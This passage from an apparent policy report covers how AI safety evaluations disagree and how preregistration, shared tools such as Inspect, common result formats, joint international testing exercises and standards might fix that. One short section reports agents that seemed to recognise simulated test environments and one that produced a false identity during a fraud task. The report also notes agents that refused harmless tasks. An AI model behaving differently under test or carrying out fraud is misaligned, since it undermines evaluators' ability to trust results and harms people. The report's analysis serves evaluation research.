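Buyers could protect themselves by demanding all five results and deciding in advance how many passes to require. If they required all five, an unsafe chatbot would pass once in 100,000 attempts. But if each tool also wrongly failed a safe chatbot 10% of the time, a safe one would pass only 59% of the time. Requiring three passes out of five would reduce both kinds of error to about 0.9%. These figures assume that the tools' errors are independent.

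A developer can also get a favorable result from a single tool by choosing the wording. With a limit of 20% harmful answers, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under three of Zhang's 12 wordings and failed under the other nine. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that laws such as the EU's AI Act allow this when they require evaluations without specifying what counts as valid evidence.

An official recommendation doesn't guarantee that a tool is sound. DSIT cites *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. According to VentureBeat, the review covered 18 tools used by governments and international organisations, and about seven contained "faulty fixes". The problems included measures that researchers had found unsuitable outside their original purpose. Some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build AI systems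 that such tools assess.

The review's sample is small, and the faults were mainly in tools for measuring fairness or explaining an AI system's decisions, so it provides little evidence about today's safety benchmarks. But a developer can cite a government's endorsement of a flawed tool to defend a lenient result. Kaye and Dixon recommend that governments review the tools they publish, document how those tools should be used and check for conflicts of interest.

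### Registering tests and publishing every result

Advance registration makes it harder to choose a method after seeing the result. Before testing the chatbot, the evaluator would file a plan with an outside organization. The plan would name the chatbot's version, the questions, the settings, the grader's exact instructions and the pass mark. If the questions had to stay secret, the evaluator could file a digital fingerprint of them instead, which would reveal any later change.

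Gringras borrowed this practice from medicine and psychology. In his study, identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI grader would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. Because he had registered the AI grader as the main method, readers can be more confident that he did not pick it for its results.

A registered plan can still change. Gringras added a sixth model and replaced his original sycophancy questions after realising that they tested factual knowledge about AI. Registration lets readers see such changes and judge the reasons for them.

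A developer could still commission five tests privately and register only the one it expected to pass. Evaluators, rather than developers, should therefore have to register every commission before starting work, including any that the client later cancels, and then publish all the results. This wouldn't catch a developer that tried out public benchmarks on its own computers, but the owner of a secret test could record every run.

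Evaluators should also publish enough detail for others to interpret the score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want reports to include the grading model and its version, its instructions, the threshold and evidence that the grader is accurate. Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores from several wordings of those instructions. This takes fairly little extra work because the evaluator only has to regrade existing answers. Zhang's 12 wordings produced nearly 29,000 judgements from about 2,400 answers.

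A range shows how uncertain a score is but not which end is closer to the truth. To find out, people need to read some of the answers. If the university's and the charity's graders disagreed about 40 of the 1,000 answers, pharmacists could review those 40 in an afternoon. They should also check a sample of the others, in case both graders made the same mistake.

The two teams could find the cause of their disagreement by swapping parts of their tools. If the charity's grader also failed the system's answers to the university's questions, the scoring would be a likely cause. If it passed them, the teams should look at the questions and settings.

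### Disagreement about what safety means

Some disagreements are useful because they show that a property has no agreed definition. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84. On privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, lower than the 0.69 correlation between privacy rankings and rankings on other subjects within the same benchmark.

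Some of the answers that divided the graders explained how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information, without giving instructions. One person may see a privacy risk in such an answer, and another a useful warning. If a government made everyone use the same privacy benchmark, the scores would be consistent, but the government would have decided, without any discussion, whether these answers count as a risk.

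Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings for a similar reason. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. Several imperfect ratings can also be more informative together than any one alone. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, by Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, used other agencies' ratings to correct for random errors in each agency's ratings. This typically made the estimated relationship between ratings and stock returns about twice as strong.

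That argument doesn't apply to every kind of difference. The differences between the three MMLU programs had nothing to do with values, and users gained when two of the programs began to produce matching scores. Aggregate Confusion makes a similar distinction: investors may reasonably want raters with different priorities, but raters who disagree about observable facts have a problem to fix.

The pharmacy manager can treat the two reports in the same way. If the university and charity disagree about whether an answer gives the correct dose, at least one of them is wrong, and a pharmacist can determine which. If they disagree about whether refusing to help in an emergency is unsafe, both positions are reasonable. The manager should then ask for separate figures for dangerous advice (0.8%) and harmful refusals (3%), and set a limit for each.

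## Shared software and result formats

The university and the charity could find the source of their disagreement by swapping graders, but each would first have to run the other's software and read the other's files. If they store questions and answers differently, somebody has to write a conversion program. Both would gain from a common format, but they may fail to agree on one because each would prefer the format its own staff already use.

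### Two groups and two formats

Suppose the university uses format X and the charity uses format Y. The table gives each group's benefit from every combination of choices, with the university's first.

| | Charity chooses X | Charity chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **University chooses X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **University chooses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Economists call this a coordination game. If both groups use X, the charity gets 2 and would get only 1 by going back to Y on its own, so it stays. For the same reason, the university stays if both use Y. Either agreement is stable, but the university prefers X and the charity prefers Y.

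They can easily fail to agree. Each does best by keeping its own format, X for the university and Y for the charity, unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to keep theirs. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either format, both keep their own and get 1, although each would have got 2 even from agreeing on the format it liked less.

A grant can make format X the best choice for both groups, whatever the other does. Suppose a funder gives 2.5 to every user of X. The charity then gets 4.5 from X if the university also chooses X and 3.5 if the university chooses Y, compared with 1 and 3 from Y. The university gets 5.5 from X if the charity also chooses X and 3.5 if the charity chooses Y, compared with 1 and 2 from Y. Any grant above 2 has the same effect. With a smaller grant, the charity would still prefer Y if it expected the university to choose Y.

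Paying both groups costs the funder more than 4, while agreement raises their total benefit only from 2 to 5. The groups keep the money, so it isn't wasted, but the funder could spend less. It could instead promise to pay a group slightly more than 2 only if that group adopts X and the other doesn't. As long as both groups trusted the promise, X would again be each group's best choice whatever the other did, so both would adopt it and the funder would never have to pay.

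A grant for adopting a shared format can end once enough groups have switched, because nobody gains by dropping a format that everyone else uses. But a free-rider problem requires somebody to keep paying, because when 100 users share the cost of the dose test, each gains by dropping out, whatever the others do. Shared software has both problems. Its users have good reason to stay with it, but each can leave the repairs to somebody else.

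### How Inspect divides a test

AISI's Inspect has probably come closest to being a common framework for AI safety tests. The framework's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, divides a test into three parts:

- **The dataset** is usually a table with two columns. One holds the question, and the other holds the right answer or guidance for the grader.
- **The solver** is the procedure for getting an answer. The simplest one sends the question to the model and collects the reply. Others add instructions, ask the model to criticise its own draft, or let it use tools.
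- **The scorer** grades the result, for example by comparing text or by asking a model to judge it.

The documentation's example tests whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then review its answer. The scorer uses a model to grade the result. The tester names the model in the command that starts the test, so running the same test on a competitor's model means changing a few words.

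Because the parts are separate, the university and the charity could swap datasets or scorers without rewriting either test. Inspect also saves a log of each run, where pharmacists could find the answers they need to review.

### Why other evaluators switched

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes the choice between keeping its own framework and moving to Inspect. Apollo had built the framework for its own needs and had run tens of thousands of test items with it. It expected that moving its tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs, and would leave it with less control over the design. Apollo's engineers also cared more than Inspect's developers did about type safety, which catches some programming errors early.

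Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used different frameworks. It described Inspect as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Apollo switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, during which AISI's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features by the next morning. Much like the grant in the example, free software and fast support made Inspect attractive even before everyone else used it.

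METR is also moving to Inspect. It has cut back on new features for its own framework and recommends Inspect for new projects, according to METR's *Vivaria*. It has also built a platform on Inspect and contributes code to it, as an engineer at METR explains in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. But Apollo and METR do work very similar to AISI's, so their decisions are weaker evidence that Inspect would suit a hospital or a laboratory that tests robots.

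AISI says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. One of them, who reported on a grant through the funding website Manifund, planned to work for two months but worked for seven and made 56 changes across the Inspect projects.

### From one collection to a register

A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made tests. Before it existed, organisations adapted the same benchmarks separately, and AISI said this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers helped to build the collection. Over five weeks, a manager led five to ten engineers in rewriting published benchmarks for Inspect. They then ran leading models on part of each benchmark and investigated any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were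 fairly common, because researchers often don't publish their exact settings.

The collection eventually became too large to keep in one software package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* counts more than 120 evaluations and gives two reasons why a single package was no longer practical. First, evaluations relied on conflicting versions of other software, so updating one could break another. Second, thorough checks slowed contributions, but without them users couldn't tell which evaluations were reliable.

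Since 8 May 2026, builders have kept new tests in their own online repositories and submitted a short file with their location. Most quality checks now inform users instead of blocking a submission. Tests are therefore easier to share, but users have to judge more for themselves. The older tests remain in the central package, which the London non-profit Generality Labs maintains. Generality Labs accepts code changes only from approved contributors, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

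### A common record for results

Groups that use different software can still report their results in the same way. The EvalEval Coalition, which Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host, has developed a format for this called Every Eval Ever. A record has up to five parts. For the university's dose test, it might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry for the dose test |
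|---|---|
| Source | The university ran the test and is independent of the developer |
| Model | The chatbot's version and the service through which the university reached it |
| Settings | The maximum answer length and the amount of randomness in the answers |
| Result | 0.8% unsafe, with a margin of error and a note that lower is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | Every question, answer and grade |

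These details can prevent false comparisons. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Two programs gave the model Llama-2-7B scores of 5.47 and 8.79 on the same text. The model's total error was the same, but one program averaged it over words and the other over tokens, the smaller pieces of text that models process.

For AI agents, the record also has to list the supporting software. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with a program called Claude Code and 42.2% with another called CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. A table that listed only the models would not show that the better program depends on the model.

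A common format can't recover details that nobody wrote down. Batzner and colleagues collected results from 31 formats. On average across those formats, only 27% of results named the service that ran the model, and 23% gave the randomness setting. The project accepts incomplete records, so users can at least see what is missing. Nobody may edit an accepted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record that links to the old one. Maintainers can mark a record as disputed, but they don't decide which of two valid results is right.

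Most evaluators don't need to change their software to take part, because the project provides converters for Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. In the example, suppose a converter raises the benefit to each group from 1 to 2.5 when the two use different formats. The university can then keep X and the charity Y, and neither would gain by switching. A good converter may therefore be a better use of public money than a grant for adopting X.

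Converters are also useful because new formats keep appearing. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026, the same month as Every Eval Ever. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send an Every Eval Ever record to Community Evals, so that the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full details. A separate package lets Inspect run tests written for the Harbor framework. The developers of Drupal, free software for building websites, have proposed combining Inspect's division of tests with Every Eval Ever's records. The proposal suggests that the two designs are useful outside AI safety, but it doesn't show that Drupal has adopted them.

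### The Evaluation Context Protocol

Every Eval Ever covers the record kept after a test, while *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, August 2026) proposes a standard connection between an AI agent and the software that tests it. The testing software can give the agent three commands: start, take the next step, and reset. After each step, the agent returns the answer the user would see, a list of the tools it used, and an explanation of its actions that doesn't have to reveal its private reasoning. It can also return a log.

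Suppose a pharmacy's agent must check a customer's prescriptions before it recommends a dose, but it skips the check and happens to recommend a safe one. A test of the final answer would pass the agent, but a test that uses the protocol could fail it because the list of tools it used would not include the prescription check.

Wattamwar and colleagues have written a working version of the protocol, with adapters for four popular programs for building agents. They acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that it finds more faults than a test of final answers, or that independently written versions work together. Nobody has used it at scale outside their own testing. In several adapters, the agent's explanation is still a block of free text, which is hard to grade consistently. The test reports also lack digital signatures, so a developer could edit one before passing it on.

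The protocol partly overlaps with Inspect, which can already connect to agents built with LangChain, one of the same four programs. Requiring the protocol would be premature. A funder could instead pay for an experiment that Wattamwar and colleagues propose, in which they would add faults to working agents and count how many each method detects. The most informative faults would leave the final answer correct, like the missing prescription check.

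### Conditions that a funder could attach to a grant

A funder that already plans to support a tool can encourage sharing without spending much more by attaching conditions to the money. The first condition would be an open licence for the software. Inspect has the MIT licence, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). The licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Anthropic already requires teams with its wellbeing grants to make their evaluations open source. The European Commission, however, will keep its tests of dangerous abilities private. It is unclear whether any public funder yet imposes the other conditions below as a set.

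Funders could also require grantees to publish results in a common format that includes the details evaluators most often omit. They shouldn't insist on one format if a free converter exists. Otherwise AISI might require one format and the Commission another, and a team funded by both would have to do the work twice. Funders also need to coordinate with each other, and there are few enough of them to agree on this in a meeting.

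Funders could also require applicants to search for existing tools before building new ones. Applicants could start with the register of Inspect tests and the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The catalogue needs some tidying, since the OECD describes Inspect in both *Inspect* and *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A search would take a day or two, which is reasonable for a £200,000 grant but too long for a short expression of interest, so funders should ask only shortlisted applicants to do it.

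Shared software needs upkeep, which is expensive. In September 2025, the team that maintained Inspect Evals published an appeal for funding on Manifund. It had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but AISI's budget constraints and a new VAT requirement left it with 1.2. Users at AISI and CAISI had complained about crashes and hidden errors. Some didn't trust the code and did their own checks, which brought back some of the duplication that Inspect Evals was meant to prevent.

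The team asked for $50,000, and small funders provided it. That would bring its budget to £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year at the same rate. The collection has about 90 evaluations, so upkeep would cost around £4,000 a year for each. This is far below the £500,000 a year in the dose-test example because it covers keeping the software working but not new questions from pharmacists. A funder could therefore add a few years of software maintenance to most grants at little cost, and decide separately whether to pay for new questions.

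### Objections to shared tools

A common format can lock in an early design. Suppose a new format would be worth 4 each to the university and the charity if both adopted it, but only 1 to a group that adopted it alone. Neither would switch from X on its own, even though both would be better off if they switched together. This is a serious risk while the technology is changing quickly. Every Eval Ever works best for text and single models, and only partly covers images and groups of agents.

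Funders can reduce the risk by reviewing their conditions every two or three years and paying for small trials of alternatives. It also helps that new versions of Every Eval Ever can add fields without changing old records. Apollo's experience is fairly encouraging, because it expected the switch to take weeks of work, not years. But a hospital with a regulator's approval for its existing procedure might find it much harder to change.

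Shared software can also give everyone the same bug, as Abbas and colleagues warn. Their checks would miss some errors, because volunteers often test a new version on only part of a benchmark to save money. Suppose a model's published score is 80%, and a bug lowers its score on the full benchmark to 75%. If the volunteers run 100 questions and accept any result within 5 percentage points of the published score, they will miss the bug about half the time. Updates to other software can introduce new errors later, without anyone noticing.

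Separate tools would also have bugs, though, and fewer people would look for them. When somebody fixes a shared tool, every user can get the correction. A common record makes old results easier to correct because it names the software and its version. If the March version cut off safety warnings, evaluators could find every score it produced and rerun those tests.

Dependence on one government's budget is a harder problem. AISI cut the maintenance contract while evaluators in several countries relied on Inspect Evals. Ministers could also steer a shared tool towards national interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want sustained government support for Inspect partly because it would give British firms a "distinct advantage", which is a weaker reason for the French or American government to support it.

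If Britain stopped paying, the open licence would let other users continue with their own copy, but they would have to fund the engineers themselves. Sharing the cost among several governments would be better. Five institutes could cover the £360,000 for Inspect Evals with £72,000 each, and if one withdrew, the other four could make up its share by adding £18,000 each. An independent non-profit could manage the money and the code. Anthropic has handed Petri, one of its own testing tools, to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that other developers would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs has relevant experience because Inspect's creator founded it.

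Some tests are too dangerous to publish because their questions, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, could help an attacker. A funder can still require a team to share its software without sharing its questions. Inspect keeps the two separate, and Every Eval Ever accepts results from private datasets without the individual questions or answers.

A few scorers are dangerous too, because a program that reliably recognises good instructions for making a weapon could help someone train a model to write them. The funder should exempt such a scorer from the open licence and have a second trusted institute keep a copy, so that at least one other team can check it. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way for outsiders to use private test sets, and each owner sets its own rules. Funders could pay for a common procedure that specifies who may run a private test, where the questions stay,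 and what the tester may take away.

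## Common test exercises

Evaluators can also coordinate without adopting the same software. In a common test exercise, each group keeps its own tools, runs them on the same task and compares its results with the others'. For the pharmacy chatbot, the exercise could go like this:

1. The university, the charity and a hospital agree on a question: how often does the chatbot give advice that could cause an overdose?
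2. They fix the materials: one version of the chatbot, 1,000 customer questions and one answer key.
3. Each group runs the test with its own software, without seeing the others' results.
4. They compare results. The university finds 8 unsafe answers, the hospital 9 and the charity 24.
5. They look for the cause. The university and the charity can disagree about at most 32 questions, so they read the answers to those. They discover that the charity's software cut off long answers before the safety warning.
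6. They write a higher limit on answer length into the instructions and run the test again.

If the charity had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its figure of 2.4%.

### Three scores for one maths test

Government AI institutes have held several such exercises through an international network founded in November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three public benchmarks they used: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and a test of knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU). The institutes wanted to practise testing together, and they knew that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much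 about the model.

On the maths problems, the US institute scored the model at 96.4%, the British one at 94.8% and Singapore's at 89.9%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and logs, they found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on reasoning length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, which may be why their final scores were closer to each other than to Britain's.

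The reading test also produced different scores, though no team had made a mistake. On a measure that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the US team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The US team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two teams gave only basic instructions, to which Singapore added four worked examples and Britain added none. The US score is more useful for estimating the best the model can do, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes found it helpful to report the whole range.

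Only the US ran the language test, so its results could not be compared with another institute's. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the US team had written its worked examples in English for every language, and the institutes thought that examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and produced 6,000 translated prompts.

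Singapore ran the main test in all ten languages, and an AI model graded the answers. Its grades looked fairly similar across languages, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that reviewers who spoke those languages disagreed with the model on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten. The disagreement rate was 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. The reviewers were also an imperfect reference, because some languages had few of them and, even with detailed guides, they found room for different interpretations within one language.

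In a separate strand on hacking, Britain tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of which France had built for its own use. The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect throughout, which saved time when they reviewed the results. But because only one institute ran both benchmarks, a mistake like the one in Singapore's first maths score would have been harder to notice. The language strand did have a partial check, because Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

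### What counts as a safe agent

Nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most of the tasks came from existing benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to send stolen funds.

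On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These figures may overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed some harmless tasks if it refused or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed this way. An incompetent agent could therefore get the same mark as one that leaked a password. The members concluded that reviewers should record competence separately from safety.

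Two AI models also graded the agents. They disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases on average, and the disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In some cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for starting, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

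Some members varied the method. France tried simpler instructions after noticing that the grader had to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. South Korea changed the randomness of one agent's answers and found no significant effect on safety. But in the British-led hacking strand, one of the two models became less accurate as randomness increased, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Evaluators should therefore expect that a setting with no effect on one model may affect another.

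The hacking strand also showed why evaluators should read the logs. The two models ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but their scores may understate their abilities. Doubling the limit on the text they could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
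|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other members with a recorded role | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking, hacking | Leaks, fraud, hacking |
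| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Main source of disagreement | Software settings and prompts | AI grader against human reviewers | AI graders against human reviewers; unclear pass rules |

A hospital cannot use these exercises to choose a model. The members did not name the models in the third exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the second, does not link the results to either model. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from chance alone.

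### Guidance without a fourth exercise

The network still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of evaluation. The United Kingdom coordinates the network for 2026.

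In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, find out the most a model can do, and keep useful logs. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They had earlier failed to agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

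But as of October 2026, the network had published no joint test since July 2025. The guide may spread the lessons of the first three exercises, but nobody will know whether it works until several evaluators follow it and compare their scores. A fourth exercise could usefully test this, ideally with evaluators who did not help write the guide.

### Secret data at NIST

A common test can also be fully centralised, with one body holding secret data and scoring everyone. NIST launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

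NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which combine images with text:

- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and a model has to help with controlling them. The test has 641 trials.
- **Human genomes.** A model has to help check genetic variants, in 10,000 trials.
- **Public safety.** A model has to recognise emergencies and similar events in images, in 3,000 trials.

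These tests measure how well a model does useful work, not how much harm it could cause. NIST will publish each model's name, the organisation that submitted it, and its scores with their uncertainty, as well as a summary report at least once a year. The programme is still at an early stage. It launched with results for only one example model, and NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results may not carry over to new data and tasks, so a good score on genomes would be little evidence that a model gives good advice on medicine doses.

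Central scoring removes most of the differences that caused problems in the network's first exercise, because every model is tested with the same software and scoring rule. But it also leaves no second laboratory's scores to compare, and comparing laboratories' scores is what exposed those differences. NIST could restore that check by letting another trusted institute run a sample of the secret tests with its own software.

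### TREC and its economic return

NIST has run common tests of search systems for much longer. In the early 1990s, researchers had no large collections of documents to test these systems on and no standard way to compare results. NIST researcher Donna Harman had built a large collection for DARPA, the US military research agency, and persuaded the agency to share it. In 1992 NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, which supplied about 750,000 documents, over 60 times as many as the largest collection in common use.

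Each TREC collection consists of documents, search requests, and judgements about which documents are relevant to each request. Participants run their own search systems and submit the results for judging. They then meet at a workshop to discuss what worked and what failed. The contests continue, and TREC's *Impact* lists proceedings up to the thirty-third conference, in November 2024.

TREC differs from AITE mainly in that researchers can keep using its data. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey in which 85% of those who had used TREC's data collections called them very important to their research. Only 55% of those who had attended the workshops said the same of the workshops. Almost half of all respondents had used the collections for tasks that TREC never studied. AITE gives up most of this benefit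 by keeping its data secret, though NIST could release old questions once it has replaced them.

The same study estimated that TREC produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for every dollar spent. Rowe and colleagues worked for RTI International, a research institute that NIST had hired. They compared the years from 1991 to 2009 with what would have happened without TREC. They asked researchers how much TREC's resources were worth to them, a method called contingent valuation. The estimate covers American organisations, and 93 of the 404 people who replied worked in the US.

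Rowe and colleagues then discounted costs and benefits by 7% a year, so that later dollars counted for less. In 1991 values, the costs were $15.9 million and the benefits respondents reported were $53.3 million, which gives the ratio of 3.35. The higher ratio comes from extending the answers to similar organisations that had not replied, which raised the benefits to $80.7 million. Neither figure includes the time better search engines saved the public. Respondents' estimates implied that this was up to 3.15 billion hours in the US between 1999 and 2009.

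The estimate depends on people's opinions of a programme they used. All but one or two of the 93 American respondents had worked with TREC's collections, and researchers who found TREC useless had little reason to fill in the survey. Respondents may therefore have overstated the benefits, but even at the lower ratio, TREC would have covered its costs with only 30% of the benefits they reported. A bigger doubt is that somebody else might have built large collections a few years later, although Rowe and colleagues found no other organisation working on the problem at the time.

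The ratio is a poor forecast for a new AI test. NIST says it chose programmes for such studies because they seemed to have helped industry, rather than at random. TREC also filled an obvious gap, whereas AI already has thousands of benchmarks. TREC's influence on web search faded after the early 2000s, when search companies' collections became much larger than its own. But the programme cost about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars, so a government could try something similar for AI without risking much money.

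### Agreement and accuracy

A common exercise can show whether several groups get the same result from the same method and, if they don't, help them find out why. But it can't show whether the questions they share are realistic.

Agreement between groups also can't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. One agent produced a false identity and an application for a social security number, and said that people should use such simulations responsibly.

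### The cost for small organisations

Taking part requires a lot of staff time. In the third exercise, reviewers had 312 records to read for each language, 156 for each agent. At 15 minutes per record, that is 78 hours, or about two weeks for one person. Someone also had to translate 156 tasks and 132 tools and check that they still matched. If a non-profit needed a total of four weeks of one person's time, it would cost about $15,000 at the salary IFP assumes for CAISI's technical staff. That is a significant sum for a charity that receives nothing for taking part, though a small one for a government.

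Paying for staff time would not give small participants much control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined each institute's role and found that the leaders always ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the three exercises, so lack of money may not be the main obstacle. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis.

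An institute that never runs the models gets less practice at testing and can't catch an error in the leader's software. The paper therefore recommends that each participant have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the data they helped create. A funder could make these terms a condition of its support.

A small organisation can take part in AITE with less work. A charity with 1,000 secret dose questions could offer them to NIST as a data provider and get scores for leading models without running any tests itself, though NIST chooses early datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

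### Rivalry and access to models

China does not belong to the network, so Chinese institutes have not taken part in its comparisons of methods. CAISI, the American member, also has a more adversarial task. A NIST presentation lists research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. Chinese officials have reason to distrust the results, and American officials would similarly doubt a Chinese test of an American model. The two sides could still run the same benchmark on the same downloadable model and exchange logs. Neither would need the other's permission to use the model, and a disagreement over a maths test would reveal few secrets.

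Unreleased models are much harder to test jointly. In its first two exercises, the network named only downloadable models, which any member could run. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers of non-public models usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and can influence the work's timing, scope and publication. A joint test by five institutes might need five contracts, and one government could still interrupt it, as the White House's request to withhold models from AISI showed. Differences between the institutes' results would also be difficult to explain, because the logs of a successful cyberattack might be too dangerous to share.

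The institutes could avoid part of this problem by practising on a downloadable model first. If five of them tested it separately and their scores agreed within a percentage point, outsiders would have more reason to trust whichever one later got access to an unreleased model. This would work best if that institute kept its software and settings the same. If it had to change them for the new model, it could retest the downloadable model with the changes and check that the score still matched.

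## Standards, accreditation and professional bodies

Like the members of the public in DSIT's focus groups, the pharmacy manager would probably look for a certificate rather than read the logs of a joint test. But a certificate is only as reliable as the standard behind it and the assessor who issued it. Governments and evaluators are still working out who should write AI standards and who should check the assessors.

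### From a standard to a certificate

Suppose experts had agreed on a standard for medicine chatbots. A chatbot would get its certificate in four steps:

1. A standards committee writes the requirements, such as a limit of 1% on unsafe dose advice and rules for measuring it.
2. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that a testing laboratory has competent staff, sound methods and good records.
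3. The laboratory tests the chatbot.
4. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate for one version of the chatbot, with its settings and the date.

UKAS would never test the chatbot itself. But it could withdraw the laboratory's accreditation, so the laboratory would have a reason to test carefully even when the chatbot's maker was paying.

ISO and IEC publish most international standards for AI, often jointly. Buyers can easily confuse standards that cover a company's management, those that cover testing and those that cover assessors.

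| What it covers | Example | Status | What it would mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | The maker has procedures for managing AI, such as a way to handle complaints about bad advice |
| Test methods | An ISO/IEC guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems | A technical specification, a type of document for subjects still under development | The maker has guidance on which qualities to test |
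| Assessors | ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in 2025 | The body that certified the maker's procedures is competent to do so |

A company could follow the management standard and the quality guide, hire a certification body that meets ISO/IEC 42006, and still sell a chatbot that gives unsafe advice in 3% of its answers. According to the AI Standards Hub, the quality guide sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system, so the company couldn't use it to determine whether 3% is too high.

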